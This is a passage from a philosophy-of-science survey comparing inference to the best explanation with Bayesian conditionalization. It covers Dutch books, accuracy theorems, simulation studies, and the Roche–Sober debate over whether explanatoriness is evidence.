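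These likelihoods are wrong, since by hypothesis the chances are 0.8 and 0.5. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, raises this objection with an urn of three balls and shows that any bonus above zero makes such a prior violate the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances. Adjusting the credence in heads does not fix the problem for the coin, because that credence would have to be 4/7 to give the right likelihood for the biased coin and 7/10 for the fair coin.

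Pettigrew adds that a bookmaker can exploit the switch, because a person who moves from one prior to another without learning anything violates conditionalization. She would avoid this if she held the altered prior from the beginning, but then she would be relying on the prior claim rather than adding a bonus. This version of the prior claim is implausible, because it requires her to have a credence of 0.44 that a coin will land heads on the supposition that it is fair.

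### Explanations at different levels

A separate objection concerns credences held at a single time. Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, describes four urns. Urn 1 holds four white balls, urn 2 holds two black and two white, urn 3 holds three black and one white, and urn 4 holds four black. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two pairs of urns, 1 and 4 if it lands heads or 2 and 3 if it lands tails, and then tosses again to choose one urn from that pair. Without seeing either toss, you draw a ball from the chosen urn, and it is black.

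Two questions now arise, and each has its own best explanation. Among the urns, urn 4 best explains the black ball, because it made black certain and was no less probable than the others to begin with. As for the first toss, tails is the better explanation, since black had a probability of 5/8 on tails and 1/2 on heads. But tails rules out urn 4. With a bonus of 1/8 for the best answer to each question, the credences are:

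| Hypothesis | Conditionalization | Bonus of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 5/9 | 7/11 |
| Heads | 4/9 | 4/11 |
| Urn 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Urn 2 | 2/9 | 2/11 |
| Urn 3 | 3/9 | 3/11 |
| Urn 4 | 4/9 | 6/11 |

Once you have drawn a black ball, heads is true exactly when urn 4 is the chosen urn. Conditionalization gives both a credence of 4/9. The bonus rule gives heads 4/11 and urn 4 6/11, which breaks the probability axioms. It also exposes you to a simpler Dutch book than Lewis's. You would pay £7 for a ticket that returns £11 on tails and £6 for a ticket that returns £11 on urn 4. Exactly one ticket will pay, so you spend £13 to get £11 back. You make both bets at the same moment, so you can't reply that you changed your mind between them.

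Climenhaga shows that bonuses of any size cause the trouble, and so does a more general formula of Douven's, which gives graded bonuses and penalties to all the hypotheses. He also raises a parallel problem for people who simply believe the best explanation when it is probable enough. Suppose a jury knows that Mr Boddy was killed with the revolver, which leaves three equally probable stories: Plum killed him in unplanned self-defence, Plum planned to kill him for money, or Green planned to kill him in self-defence. Plum is the killer in two of the three, the motive is self-defence in two, and the killing is planned in two. Each of these answers has a probability of 2/3 and explains the use of the revolver better than its rival, yet they cannot all be true.

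Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers had tried to exclude cases like the urns with a formal assumption that if two hypotheses exclude each other, the bonus for "one or the other" must equal the sum of their separate bonuses. Heads amounts to "urn 1 or urn 4", so it would have to receive urn 4's bonus. Climenhaga answers that the bonus would then go to the worse explanation, because heads differs from tails only in making the black ball less probable.

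A defender could instead award the bonus only to complete descriptions, such as "heads and urn 4", and calculate every other credence from those. This restores coherence, but Climenhaga objects that nobody can formulate such descriptions outside toy cases, and that a complete history of the world isn't what people usually mean by an explanation. The result also depends heavily on which level of description receives the bonus. Someone who applies it to the urns and derives the rest gets 6/11 for heads, while someone who applies it to the coin toss gets 4/11. Someone who conditionalizes gets 4/9 either way. The defender therefore needs a reason to favour one level, which the bonus rule does not provide.

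The remaining option is to use the rule only where explanations at different levels do not conflict. Climenhaga doubts that people can tell in advance whether they will conflict. A doctor may look for both the physical cause of a headache and the habits behind it, and discover only later that the best answers conflict. He also varies the urn case so that either result of the first toss leaves a small chance of each of the other two urns. Tails and urn 4 are then compatible, but the bonus rule still produces incoherent credences. He concedes that this does not conclusively rule out a restricted rule.

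Climenhaga also rejects conditionalization as a universal rule. In his view, people who start with irrational credences should not carry them forward, and explanation matters to how probable a hypothesis objectively is given the evidence.

### What a person's own prior favours

Pettigrew agrees with Douven that exposure to a sure loss does not by itself make a rule irrational, since few people meet a bookmaker who could exploit it. He relies more on a theorem that Brown proved in 1976, which covers any decision a person might face after getting her evidence. Suppose she must plan now how she will update, and will later choose whichever option looks best by her updated credences. The plan to conditionalize then has at least as high an expected payoff as any other plan, calculated with her present credences.

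Suppose that, after the coin lands heads, a stranger offers a ticket for 64p that pays £1 if the coin is biased. Someone who uses the bonus rule has a credence of 2/3 that it is biased and buys the ticket. Someone who conditionalizes has a credence of 8/13 and declines. Before the toss, both thought such a ticket would be worth about 61.5p if the coin landed heads, so by her own earlier judgement, the bonus user overpays by about 2.5p.

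Pettigrew extends the theorem to a lifetime of decisions, assuming that a person's evidence at each time also reveals which decision she then faces. Douven had pointed out that scientists' credences influence which experiments they run next, so a rule that seems worse today might serve them better in the long run. Pettigrew replies that the extended theorem covers research too, because choosing an experiment is one more decision, and its payoff can be the accuracy of the credences the scientist eventually reaches.

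A parallel theorem concerns accuracy. On any strictly proper measure of accuracy, a person's prior gives conditionalization at least as good an expected score as any other rule. A measure is strictly proper if any coherent set of credences has a better expected score than every alternative, when the expectation is calculated with those credences. A common example is the Brier score, which penalizes a credence of x in a hypothesis by (1 − x)² if the hypothesis is true and by x² if it is false. Given heads, the prior for the coin assigns an expected penalty of 0.2367 to a credence of 8/13 and 0.2393 to a credence of 2/3.

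These results depend on the person's own prior, which she may have reason to distrust. Pettigrew answers that if she knows something her prior leaves out, she should add it to the prior and then conditionalize. He also has an argument that does not depend on expectations. For any combination of a prior and a non-Bayesian rule, some other prior combined with conditionalization is more accurate in total in every possible world. A person who plans to use the bonus rule could therefore have chosen a combination that is certain to be more accurate, but she would have to give up her prior.

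### Simulations of speed and accuracy

Several computer simulations have favoured the bonus rule, which is surprising given these theorems. If a simulation picks the true hypothesis at random according to the prior, generates the evidence according to the likelihoods, and scores the final credences with a strictly proper measure, then conditionalizing on all the evidence must give the best average score over enough runs. So when the bonus rule scores better, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

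Douven's own simulations, as Pettigrew describes them, use an urn of ten balls, each violet or green. The simulated agents start with equal credence in each of the eleven hypotheses about how many are violet. For each possible urn, the computer runs 1,000 sequences of 500 draws, putting the ball back after each draw. One agent conditionalizes after each draw, while another uses the bonus rule. Douven finds the draw at which each agent's credence in the true hypothesis is most likely to pass 0.9 for the first time. For every urn, that draw comes earlier under the bonus rule. The same is true if he counts only the occasions on which the credence then stays above 0.9. He suggests that any researcher would want to be able to announce a new treatment before her Bayesian competitors.

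Pettigrew shows that absurd rules can win by this measure. Suppose an agent ignores everything until the tenth draw, then becomes certain that the urn contains exactly as many violet balls as she has drawn so far, and never changes her mind. If she ever becomes confident of the truth, she does so at the tenth draw, earlier than either of Douven's agents. She will often be wrong forever, but that does not count against her on this measure.

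The choice of threshold has a similar effect. If people announce that the coin is biased once their credence passes 0.65, the bonus user announces it after a single head, while the conditionalizer waits. By both people's priors, the announcement will be wrong in 5 cases out of 13. A conditionalizer who accepts that risk can lower her threshold to 0.6 and announce just as early. Pettigrew argues that the sensible threshold for a medical treatment depends on how bad it is to announce too early or too late, and that Brown's theorem favours conditionalizing however bad each of those is. He makes the same objection to a game in which Douven has the two agents raise a hand whenever their credence in some hypothesis passes 0.9. In a simplified version that awards a point for being right and deducts one for being wrong, a sensible Bayesian would raise her hand whenever her credence was above 0.5.

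Douven's results on accuracy are harder to dismiss. He ran 1,000 sequences of 1,000 draws for each urn and compared the agents' Brier scores after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws. At every stage and for every urn, the bonus user was more likely to be the more accurate agent, especially when the balls were all or nearly all of one colour. But she won by small margins and lost by large ones, so the conditionalizer was more accurate on average.

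This pattern already appears with a single toss of the coin. With equal numbers of biased and fair coins, and accuracy measured by the Brier penalty for the credence in bias, the bonus user is more accurate whenever the toss favours the truth. This happens 65 per cent of the time, when a biased coin lands heads or a fair one lands tails. She gains an average of 0.035 in those cases and loses an average of 0.074 in the other 35 per cent, so overall she is worse off by about 0.003 per toss.

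Douven thinks it is reasonable to care more about being the more accurate agent most of the time than about average accuracy. Pettigrew compares this to giving a patient a drug with three equally likely effects: a very slight improvement, a slight improvement, and terrible harm. The drug would help in two cases out of three, but nobody should prescribe it. Some decision theorists allow people to weigh good and bad outcomes differently from expected utility theory, but even they reject an option that is worse than another in every possible world. Pettigrew's last theorem shows that the bonus rule is such an option. His comparison is persuasive about medicine, but it is less obvious that large errors in a credence are always as serious as the Brier score implies. Someone who thinks they are not can choose a different strictly proper measure, and the theorem will still hold.

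The gains also depend on how well the prior fits the world. In the coin example, the bonus helps with biased coins and hurts with fair ones. If both start at 0.5 and more than about 61 per cent of the coins are biased, a bonus user is on average more accurate than a conditionalizer. Douven has presented it as an advantage that the size of the bonus can vary with the context, while Bayes' rule has nothing similar to adjust. But to choose the right size, a person must know something about the coins she will meet. If she knows that most are biased, she can start with a higher credence in bias, conditionalize, and do better than she would with any bonus.

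### Groups, dim light and asset prices

Douven and Wenmackers (2017) extended the simulations to groups. Each agent has an urn with the same unknown mix of balls. In each round, she draws some balls, updates on them, learns the other agents' credences, and averages her credences with those that are close enough to her own. They tried bonuses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a similar range of thresholds for closeness. One combination of bonus and threshold gave lower average Brier inaccuracy than conditionalization at any threshold, for every proportion of violet balls except 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. They concluded that explanationism does better once people take account of each other's opinions.

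Pettigrew objects that the supposed Bayesians in this simulation are Bayesian for only half of each cycle. Other people's credences are evidence about what those people have drawn, and a Bayesian would conditionalize on that evidence instead of averaging.

The coin example suggests why averaging might make the bonus rule look better than it is. Suppose two people each toss the same coin once and see heads. If both conditionalize, each reaches a credence of 8/13, or about 0.615, and averaging leaves them there. But two heads are stronger evidence than one, and someone who conditionalized on both would have a credence of 0.64/0.89, or about 0.72. Two people who use the bonus rule and then average stay at 0.67, which is closer to 0.72. Averaging makes people too cautious, and the bonus compensates by raising their credences. A Bayesian can instead correct for this directly by working out what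 the other person must have seen.

Pettigrew proposes a shortcut for agents who share a prior: combining their credences by a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. This gives the right answer if the agents report their credences about the tosses as well as about the coin. If they report only their credence of 8/13 for bias, the geometric average is also 8/13, which again fails to account for the second head.

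Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, consider evidence that people cannot see clearly. A magician tosses one of eleven coins, whose chances of heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When he dims the lights to half brightness, two observers, Jeff and Ibbie, are only 75 per cent sure which side came up. Jeff uses Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for uncertain evidence. He works out what his credences would be if he were sure of heads and if he were sure of tails, then averages the two, weighting each by how sure he is of that result. Ibbie does the same but adds a bonus of 0.1 for the best explanation.

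Trpin and Pellert ran 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses each, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 for high confidence. Ibbie became highly confident of the true hypothesis more often than Jeff, and considerably faster. Her credences were also generally more accurate. Jeff became confident of a false hypothesis more often than of the true one. Trpin and Pellert conclude that Ibbie's advantages are well worth the risk of a Dutch book.

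Jeff fails more because of how he treats his evidence than because he lacks a bonus. Suppose the coin always lands heads and the lights stay at half brightness. Jeff sets his credence in heads to 0.75 after every toss, even if he has seen what looked like a hundred heads in a row. His credences settle where the average chance of heads is 0.75, so he can never become 95 per cent confident that the coin always lands heads. If he treated each dim glimpse as evidence of known reliability and conditionalized on it, he would eventually identify the coin.

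Ibbie also uses a better source of information, which Jeff ignores. She gives her bonus to the coin whose chance of heads is closest to the proportion of tosses that looked more like heads than tails. In Trpin and Pellert's examples, the observers always lean towards the side that came up, so this is the actual proportion of heads. Trpin and Pellert acknowledge that they chose Ibbie's method because it works well in this setting, and that bonuses based on one toss at a time would have gone to the most extreme coins. Dellsén and Trpin, in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, have since used simulations to compare ways of extending IBE to uncertain evidence when it is a rule for inferring hypotheses outright.

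All these simulations use coins and urns. *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors for the estimation of economic agent-based models* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes 2025) tests the idea on a simulated financial market, in which many traders following their own rules produce a series of asset prices. The task is to infer the market's settings from the prices. Each hypothesis is a set of possible settings, the evidence is the rough mean and variance of the prices, and the likelihoods come from running the market many times. De Pretis and colleagues start with a uniform prior because they see no sensible way to choose another, and they hope that explanatory relations will supply some of the missing information. Their explanationist methods beat the Bayesian one most of the time, but the result depends on the circumstances and on how they measure performance.

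That dependence is to be expected, given the theorem about accuracy. A more basic problem is that explanatory quality in this study is a function of probabilities. De Pretis and colleagues set aside two proposed measures that can take negative values, because there is no standard way to convert them into bonuses. With a uniform prior, each of the measures they keep ranks the hypotheses in order of likelihood, so the bonus rewards hypotheses that the likelihoods already favoured. For example, one measure multiplies P(E | H) by P(H | E), which is proportional to the likelihood squared when the prior is uniform.

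The same is true of Douven's urns, where the best explanation is the hypothesis that makes the draws most probable. None of these simulations gives a hypothesis extra credence for being simple, unifying different phenomena or describing a mechanism. At most, they support the view that people should sometimes respond more strongly to likelihoods than conditionalization allows. Someone could accept that view and still think explanatory virtues have no bearing on credence.

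Pettigrew concludes that conditionalization is the only rational way to respond to evidence, and that IBE should not need a boost beyond what a prior and conditionalization can supply. He adds that this leaves a lot of room for explanatory considerations to influence the prior and the likelihoods. The case against a general bonus rule is strong, and Climenhaga's urn examples make it stronger because they do not depend on how much anyone minds losing bets or how they measure accuracy. A defender can still argue for a bonus under special conditions, such as in groups that can only average their opinions, where it may usefully correct for some other limitation.

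### How people actually update

In two papers from 2015, Douven and Jonah Schupbach asked instead whether people in fact give extra credence to good explanations. They reported three experiments. In the basic task, participants watched balls being drawn from one of two urns whose contents they knew. After each draw, they rated how well each urn explained the results so far and how probable it was that the balls came from it. The explanation ratings helped to predict participants' credences, beyond what the probabilities from Bayes' theorem predicted alone. In the companion paper, they replaced the ratings with formal measures of explanatory power and again argued that explanationist rules describe people's updating better than Bayes' rule does.

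These findings support the bonus rule as a description of how people reason. They also fit Tania Lombrozo's experiments in which participants greatly overrated simple explanations, and nobody takes those experiments to show that simple explanations deserve the extra credence. People's ratings of explanations could also predict their credences without their applying a bonus. A participant who misjudges how probable the draws are on each urn may base both her ratings and her credences on that mistake, in which case she could be conditionalizing correctly on the wrong likelihoods.

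## Whether explanatoriness is itself evidence

The gardener who read that standing water kills both roses and lavender became more confident that the bed was waterlogged by conditionalizing, so the claim that explanatoriness is evidence needs no new rule for updating credences. But her confidence rose only because she thought this fact was more likely to be true if the bed was waterlogged than if it was not. The claim therefore depends on whether people have reason to expect such a difference.

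The best-known argument that they do not dates from 2013. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, take a hypothesis H, an observation O, and the proposition X that if H and O were true, H would explain O. They claim that:

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O)

In other words, O screens off X from H, meaning that once a person knows O, learning X leaves the probability of H unchanged. The test compares P(H | O and X) with P(H | O). X on its own would be a poor test, because a person who has no idea whether O happened should not care that H would explain it. Comparing P(H | O and X) with P(H) would not help either, because O might raise the probability of H even if X contributed nothing.

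### Smoking and lung cancer

Their argument rests on one main example. In the version that Roche and Sober, in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, give, a researcher examines a large random sample of people over 50. She finds that 30 per cent were heavy smokers before that age, but among those who got lung cancer after 50, 70 per cent were. These invented counts fit the percentages:

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
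|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smokers | 140 | 2,860 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 6,940 | 7,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Joe is over 50 and was not in the sample. The researcher knows nothing else about him, so her credence that he smoked heavily is about 0.3. She learns that he has lung cancer and raises it to about 0.7. Then she learns X: if Joe smoked heavily and got lung cancer, the smoking would explain the cancer.

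X adds information because the correlation alone does not establish it. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a gene gives people both a craving for cigarettes and a tendency to develop lung cancer. If Fisher was right, heavy smoking does not explain anyone's cancer. But 140 of the 200 cancer patients smoked heavily whether or not he was right, so Roche and Sober conclude that the researcher's credence should stay at 0.7. A critic might object that a finite sample can mislead and that X corrects the estimate. Roche and Sober reply that their point holds however large the sample becomes.

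Evidence can favour one account of the correlation between smoking and cancer over the other. If smoking causes cancer, getting people to quit should reduce the number of cases, whereas on Fisher's account it should make no difference. They do not deny this, since their point is about a different hypothesis, which concerns Joe's smoking.

Roche and Sober also argue, more generally, that explanation runs in one direction while confirmation runs in both. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. By contrast, if heavy smoking raises the probability of lung cancer, then by Bayes' theorem lung cancer raises the probability of heavy smoking. They therefore find it unsurprising that facts about what explains what sometimes make no difference to what confirms what.

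This consideration is weaker than the example. Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, points out that only the direction of the change is symmetric, not its size. In the table, learning of Joe's cancer raises the probability that he smoked by 0.4, while learning that he smoked raises the probability of cancer by less than 0.03, from 0.02 to about 0.047. So an explanatory fact could still affect how much one thing confirms another.

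Roche and Sober also allow that facts closely tied to explanation can matter as evidence. On Carl Hempel's account, one kind of explanation requires the hypothesis H to entail the observation O. Anyone who learns that H entails O learns that O cannot count against H. Roche and Sober attribute this to the entailment and argue that whatever else explanation involves adds nothing to the evidence.

### Planets and exploding spheres

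McCain and Poston defend two objections in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*. One is that the equality fails in famous scientific cases. When physicists discovered that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, the discovery raised the theory's probability, though nobody had data on how often such theories are true.

In *Explanatoriness and evidence*, Roche and Sober (2014) reply by asking what the physicists learned. If they already knew that the theory entailed the oddity, learning that it also explained the oddity should not have made them more confident in the theory. If they did not know, they learned some mathematics. Bayesians usually assume that people already know all of logic and mathematics, which is plainly an idealization. Without that assumption, learning of the entailment can raise confidence in the theory, but Roche and Sober credit the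 increase to the entailment rather than to the explanation.

McCain and Poston answer that knowing how a theory entails an observation may just be knowing how it explains it. The physicists should not count the same fact twice, but it doesn't follow that the fact was irrelevant. This is a fair answer for anyone who thinks explanation consists of logical and probabilistic relations, but it doesn't help people who think explanation also requires something more, such as a cause, which carries evidential weight.

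Their other objection grants that the equality holds for Joe but denies that this makes explanation irrelevant. Explanatory knowledge can also make a credence more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. In one example, an urn holds 1,000 "x-spheres", some blue and some red. Sally and Tom see ten random draws, five of each colour, and both have a credence of 0.5 that the next will be blue. Only Sally knows that x-spheres explode unless the two colours are present in equal numbers. The next ten draws are all blue. Sally stays at 0.5, but if Tom started out thinking every mix equally likely, he moves to about 0.73.

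Roche and Sober say that Sally's knowledge about explosions keeps her credence steady, and that having an explanation adds nothing more. McCain and Poston reply that, on a causal view of explanation, having that knowledge is the same as having the explanation. They seem right, but the case does not support the claim that explanatoriness is evidence. Sally's explanation steadies her credence about the next sphere, but it does not raise the probability of the explanation, which she was already certain of.

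Roche and Sober go too far, however, when they say that X would not make the researcher's credence about Joe more resilient. They consider only further data about smoking and cancer. But a test might show that Joe lacks Fisher's gene. If the gene produces the whole correlation, his cancer is no longer a sign that he smoked, and her credence should fall to 0.3 or lower. If smoking causes the cancer and the gene does nothing, her credence should stay at 0.7. Learning X gives her a reason to disregard the test, so X can make her credence more resilient without raising it.

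### Whether the frequencies need an explanation

Climenhaga objects to the smoking case itself. The researcher uses the table to form a credence about someone who is not in it. Climenhaga thinks she may do so only because the figures suggest some explanatory connection: smoking causes cancer, cancer causes smoking, or something causes both. If there is no connection, the association is a huge fluke, and nobody should expect a fluke to continue. He argues roughly as follows:

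1. If there is no connection, learning that Joe has cancer should leave the researcher's credence that he smoked at 0.3.
2. Everyone agrees that learning of his cancer should in fact raise her credence.
3. The rise must therefore come from the possibility that there is a connection, so learning that there is one should raise her credence further.

Suppose that, after hearing of Joe's cancer, the researcher is 95 per cent sure of a connection. If her credence would be 0.7 given a connection and 0.3 without one, her overall credence is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68. Learning that a connection exists raises it only to 0.7, and this gain shrinks as more data remove her remaining doubt. Climenhaga accepts that credences should approach the observed frequency in this way.

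But Fisher's gene would also be a connection. If the researcher learned that Fisher was right, she would also move from 0.68 to 0.7, even though smoking would then not explain anyone's cancer. So the argument supports the relevance of the correlation having some explanation, but not the relevance of X, on which H explains O. Roche and Sober similarly point out that denying that smoking causes cancer does not make the association a fluke, because a common cause could still produce it.

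Climenhaga reaches X itself by adding the assumption that only smoking could give Joe cancer. Roche and Sober reply that the researcher's credence that Joe smoked would then be 1 as soon as she learned of his cancer, so X could not raise it. This reply defeats that version of the argument.

Roche and Sober also reject the idea that an association without a connection must be a fluke. Suppose that the price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice both rose steadily for two centuries, for unrelated reasons. High bread prices would then reliably coincide with high sea levels. Climenhaga answers that we can learn about one from the other only because each indicates the date, and that the principle holds once people know the relevant times. Roche and Sober respond that similar counterexamples involve place instead of time.

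Their description of the sample suggests a more direct answer. If smoking and cancer were unrelated in the population, a random sample like the one in the table would include about 60 heavy smokers among its 200 cancer patients, and very rarely more than 80, so finding 140 is not an accident of sampling. The association could still be a coincidence in the whole population, but Joe belongs to that population, and about 70 per cent of its cancer patients smoked heavily. Climenhaga's argument is stronger when applied to people outside the population, such as the next generation, because a coincidence in one generation gives no reason to expect the same pattern in the next.

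### A blond hair in the safe

Lange looks for realistic cases in which X does raise the probability of H. In one, a thief has stolen a jewel from a safe, and the police find a single blond hair inside. One suspect, Jones, is blond. The hair may or may not have come from the thief. The police then learn X: if Jones were the thief, that would explain why the hair is blond. Lange thinks this should increase their suspicion of Jones, because it removes some of the doubt about whether the hair came from the thief.

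Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, find it strange that X should make Jones's guilt more probable, since X rules out a possibility in which he is guilty, namely that he is the thief but the hair is not his. Lange (2020), in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not*, answers that X also counts against some possibilities in which Jones is innocent. If Jones would have left the hair had he been the thief, then Smith probably would have too, and Smith's hair is brown.

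A numerical example shows when Lange's answer works. Suppose Jones and Smith are the only suspects and are equally likely to be guilty. The hair has an even chance of being the thief's, and if it is not, it has an even chance of being blond. A blond hair is then 75 per cent likely if Jones is the thief and 25 per cent likely if Smith is, so finding one raises the credence that Jones is the thief to 0.75.

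If Jones is the thief and the hair is blond, X has a probability of two-thirds. If X is equally likely when Smith is the thief, the police should keep their credence in Jones at 0.75, as Roche and Sober's equality requires. But if Smith is the thief, the blond hair did not come from the thief, which makes it less likely that Jones would have left it either. If that lowers the probability of X to one-third, learning X raises the credence in Jones to 6/7, or about 0.86.

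Nothing in that background is far-fetched, so Lange has a genuine example. X helps because it indicates where the hair came from. If the police had already established that the hair was the thief's, they would know that Jones was guilty, and X would add nothing.

His other example is the early twentieth-century hypothesis that everything happens as if light came in discrete packets, or quanta. The hypothesis fitted the spectrum of radiation from a hot black body. Most physicists thought light was really a wave, so any further success of the hypothesis would be a coincidence. Einstein and a few others took seriously the idea that light really was quantized, so they could treat the spectrum as evidence for the hypothesis's other predictions, including one about how light knocks electrons out of metal.

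Lange compares this with tossing a coin three times. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair raises her credence in three heads from 1/8 to 1/4 when the first toss lands heads, but her credence in heads on each later toss stays at 1/2. Someone who considers every possible bias equally likely raises his credence in three heads from 1/4 to 1/2, and his credence in heads on each later toss rises to 2/3, because for him the first head is evidence about the other tosses.

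The comparison supports Lange's inequality, but the second person was already twice as confident as the first in three heads before any toss. The first toss doubles both people's credences, so his higher credence comes from expecting the tosses to be alike. Similarly, Einstein's allies would have had reason to give the quantum hypothesis more credence before they considered the black-body spectrum.

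Roche and Sober object that a coincidence is not always less probable than a common cause. Two students who hand in identical essays have probably copied, but if copiers would avoid a certain phrase, its appearance in both essays might be evidence of independent work. Lange agrees that no rule of reason favours common causes in every case. He thinks physicists were entitled to expect a common cause because surprising similarities in ordinary experience have often turned out to have one.

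### The best explanation and frequency data

The equality cannot hold in every possible case. If the researcher knew that X was true only if Joe had smoked, X would prove that he had. In the 2019 paper, Roche and Sober say that the equality holds in many realistic cases in which people have suitable frequency data, and they regret having written in 2013 that explanatoriness "cannot" provide a further boost. They can therefore accept Lange's examples.

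The argument does not depend on frequencies. In an example from their reply to Climenhaga, Jack and Jill are either brother and sister or father and daughter, and Jack has one copy of a rare gene. Under genetic theory, the probability that Jill has one copy is 0.5 in either case. Learning that Jack's gene would explain Jill's tells us that he is her father, but the probability should stay at 0.5.

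A critic might still object that the equality concerns only whether H would explain O, while IBE concerns which hypothesis explains O best. Roche and Sober therefore defend two stronger theses, again for many realistic cases with frequency data:

- O screens off from H the fact that H is the best available explanation of O.
- O screens off from H the fact that H is the best available explanation and also scores highly on the explanatory virtues.

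They argue for both using the example of a patient, Jones, who has pleurisy and a rash across the face. Lupus causes both symptoms. Flu causes pleurisy and Bloom's disease causes the rash, so the two together would also explain the symptoms. In their invented figures, 0.5 per cent of people have lupus, and 89.1 per cent of those have both symptoms. The figures are the same for people with both flu and Bloom's disease. Since 4.95 per cent of the population has both symptoms, each explanation has a probability of 0.891 × 0.005 / 0.0495 = 0.09 given the symptoms.

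Lupus unifies the symptoms by tracing them to one cause. Roche and Sober stipulate that it does at least as well on every other virtue, so it is the better explanation. But a doctor who learns this should keep her credence in lupus at 0.09, because the records show that the rival explanation, flu with Bloom's disease, is exactly as common among patients with these symptoms. In a variant, each explanation makes the symptoms certain and has a prior probability of 0.4. Lupus is now a good explanation by any reasonable standard, but its probability given the symptoms is about 0.493, which is the same as its rival's and below one half.

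This case is a serious problem for any rule that tells people to believe the best explanation in all realistic circumstances. A defender can restrict the rule to cases without frequency data, but Roche and Sober ask for a reason to do so other than escaping the counterexample. A defender could also deny that a common cause always makes an explanation more unified. Roche and Sober reply that they can construct a similar case for any virtue that one hypothesis can have more of than another while the data favor neither.

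### Lange's third option

Lange accepts that the case refutes such rules and denies that they capture IBE. He calls them "magical" because they require explanatory virtues to count in a hypothesis's favour whatever else a person believes. All other evidence depends on background beliefs. A footprint, for example, is evidence of a burglar only to someone with some idea of what makes footprints. On Lange's view, a simple hypothesis gains support when experience suggests that the phenomenon probably has a simple explanation. If experience suggested a messy explanation, IBE would favour messy hypotheses.

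Roche and Sober can respond that explanation then has no special status as evidence, since background beliefs can make any fact relevant. Suppose the researcher knows that either X is false or Joe belongs to a group in which 90 per cent of lung cancer patients smoked heavily. If she learns X, she can infer that Joe is in that group, and her credence that he smoked heavily rises to 0.9. Replacing X with "it rained on Tuesday" would have the same effect. They make a similar point about red vests. If people wearing them happened to answer questions correctly more often than others, a vest would be evidence that its wearer's answer was correct, but nobody would base a theory of inference on vests.

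Roche and Sober assume that explanatory facts matter either in themselves or only through background beliefs, as any other fact might. Lange calls this a false dichotomy because the relevant background beliefs can themselves be about explanations. Explanation makes no difference in the rain example, but it does in other cases, and Lange thinks the smoking case is one of them even though it doesn't appear to be.

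Lange asks why the researcher should apply the figures to Joe at all. She would not if Joe were an extraterrestrial. Nor would she rely on a group made up of Joe and 100 people she already knows to be heavy smokers. At least 99 per cent of that group smoked heavily, but this gives her no reason to be 99 per cent confident that Joe did. Lange thinks the researcher relies on the frequency in the general population because, unlike the frequency in the invented group, it reflects the causes that could have led Joe to smoke. The frequencies make X redundant, but her use of them already depends on beliefs about explanation.

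Lange also describes a case that doesn't involve frequencies. Eighteenth-century scientists knew that a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, and that this follows from gravity's inverse-square law. Benjamin Franklin's experiments suggested that a charged hollow conductor exerts no electrical force on anything inside it. In 1767 Joseph Priestley inferred that electricity obeys an inverse-square law too. Lange thinks this inference depended on expecting the two similar results to have similar explanations, and that no weaker assumption would explain why facts about gravity supported a claim about electricity.

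That last step is open to doubt. A critic could say, without mentioning explanation, that Priestley expected forces that behave alike in one respect to obey similar laws. Lange would probably reply that this expectation is reasonable only because the laws explain the behaviour. They would then disagree about why the expectation is reasonable, but Priestley's credence is the same on both accounts.

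In his remaining argument, Lange tries to show that nobody can do without beliefs about explanations. To know by looking that there is a red apple on the table, he says, a person must be able to tell that her eyesight is reliable in those conditions. Her past successes support this only if they involved the same sort of mechanism as the present case. Successes with green pears in sunlight may count, while reports made under a sodium lamp may not. To tell which cases count, she needs opinions about what produced her responses. Lange offers this as one way explanation could be special, and admits that the requirement seems to imply that infants and animals can't observe anything.

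*A Ferocious Response to the Screening-off Thesis*, a 2022 conference abstract, goes further in its defence by distinguishing explanatoriness as such from the explanatoriness of a particular hypothesis. It argues that even if identifying an explanation sometimes fails to raise a probability, this doesn't threaten ferocious explanationism, the view that all non-deductive reasoning rests on explanation. If no particular case can threaten that view, its defenders must support it with something other than particular cases.

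### A model in which explanation does confirm

Tešić, Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Confirmation by Explanation*, set out conditions under which the equality fails. They change X slightly, so that it now means that H would be the best available explanation of O if O were to occur. Their model makes two assumptions:

- Before anyone knows whether O has occurred, X and H are independent. Creationism might be an excellent explanation of a fossil record with nothing older than 10,000 years, but this does not support creationism, since the actual record is different.
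- If H is true, O is at least as likely when H would be its best explanation as when H would not be. If H is false, O is less likely when H would be its best explanation.

They defend the second assumption by saying that people should expect to see evidence that the true hypothesis explains well. These illustrative probabilities for O satisfy it:

| | H would best explain O | H would not best explain O |
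|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| H is false | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If H and X each start at 0.5, learning O alone raises the probability of H to 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. Learning X as well raises it to 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. In general, given the first assumption, X adds support for H exactly when the product of the top-left and bottom-right numbers exceeds the product of the other two. Here the products are 0.40 and 0.18.

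X raises the credence only because of the second assumption. If the two products were equal, X would add nothing, and Roche and Sober's equality would hold. The theorem therefore shows that someone who already expects true hypotheses to explain the evidence well can act on that expectation by conditionalizing, but it does not give a sceptic a reason to treat explanatoriness as evidence. Tešić and colleagues accept that explanation may add nothing in the smoking case, where observed frequencies fix the credences.

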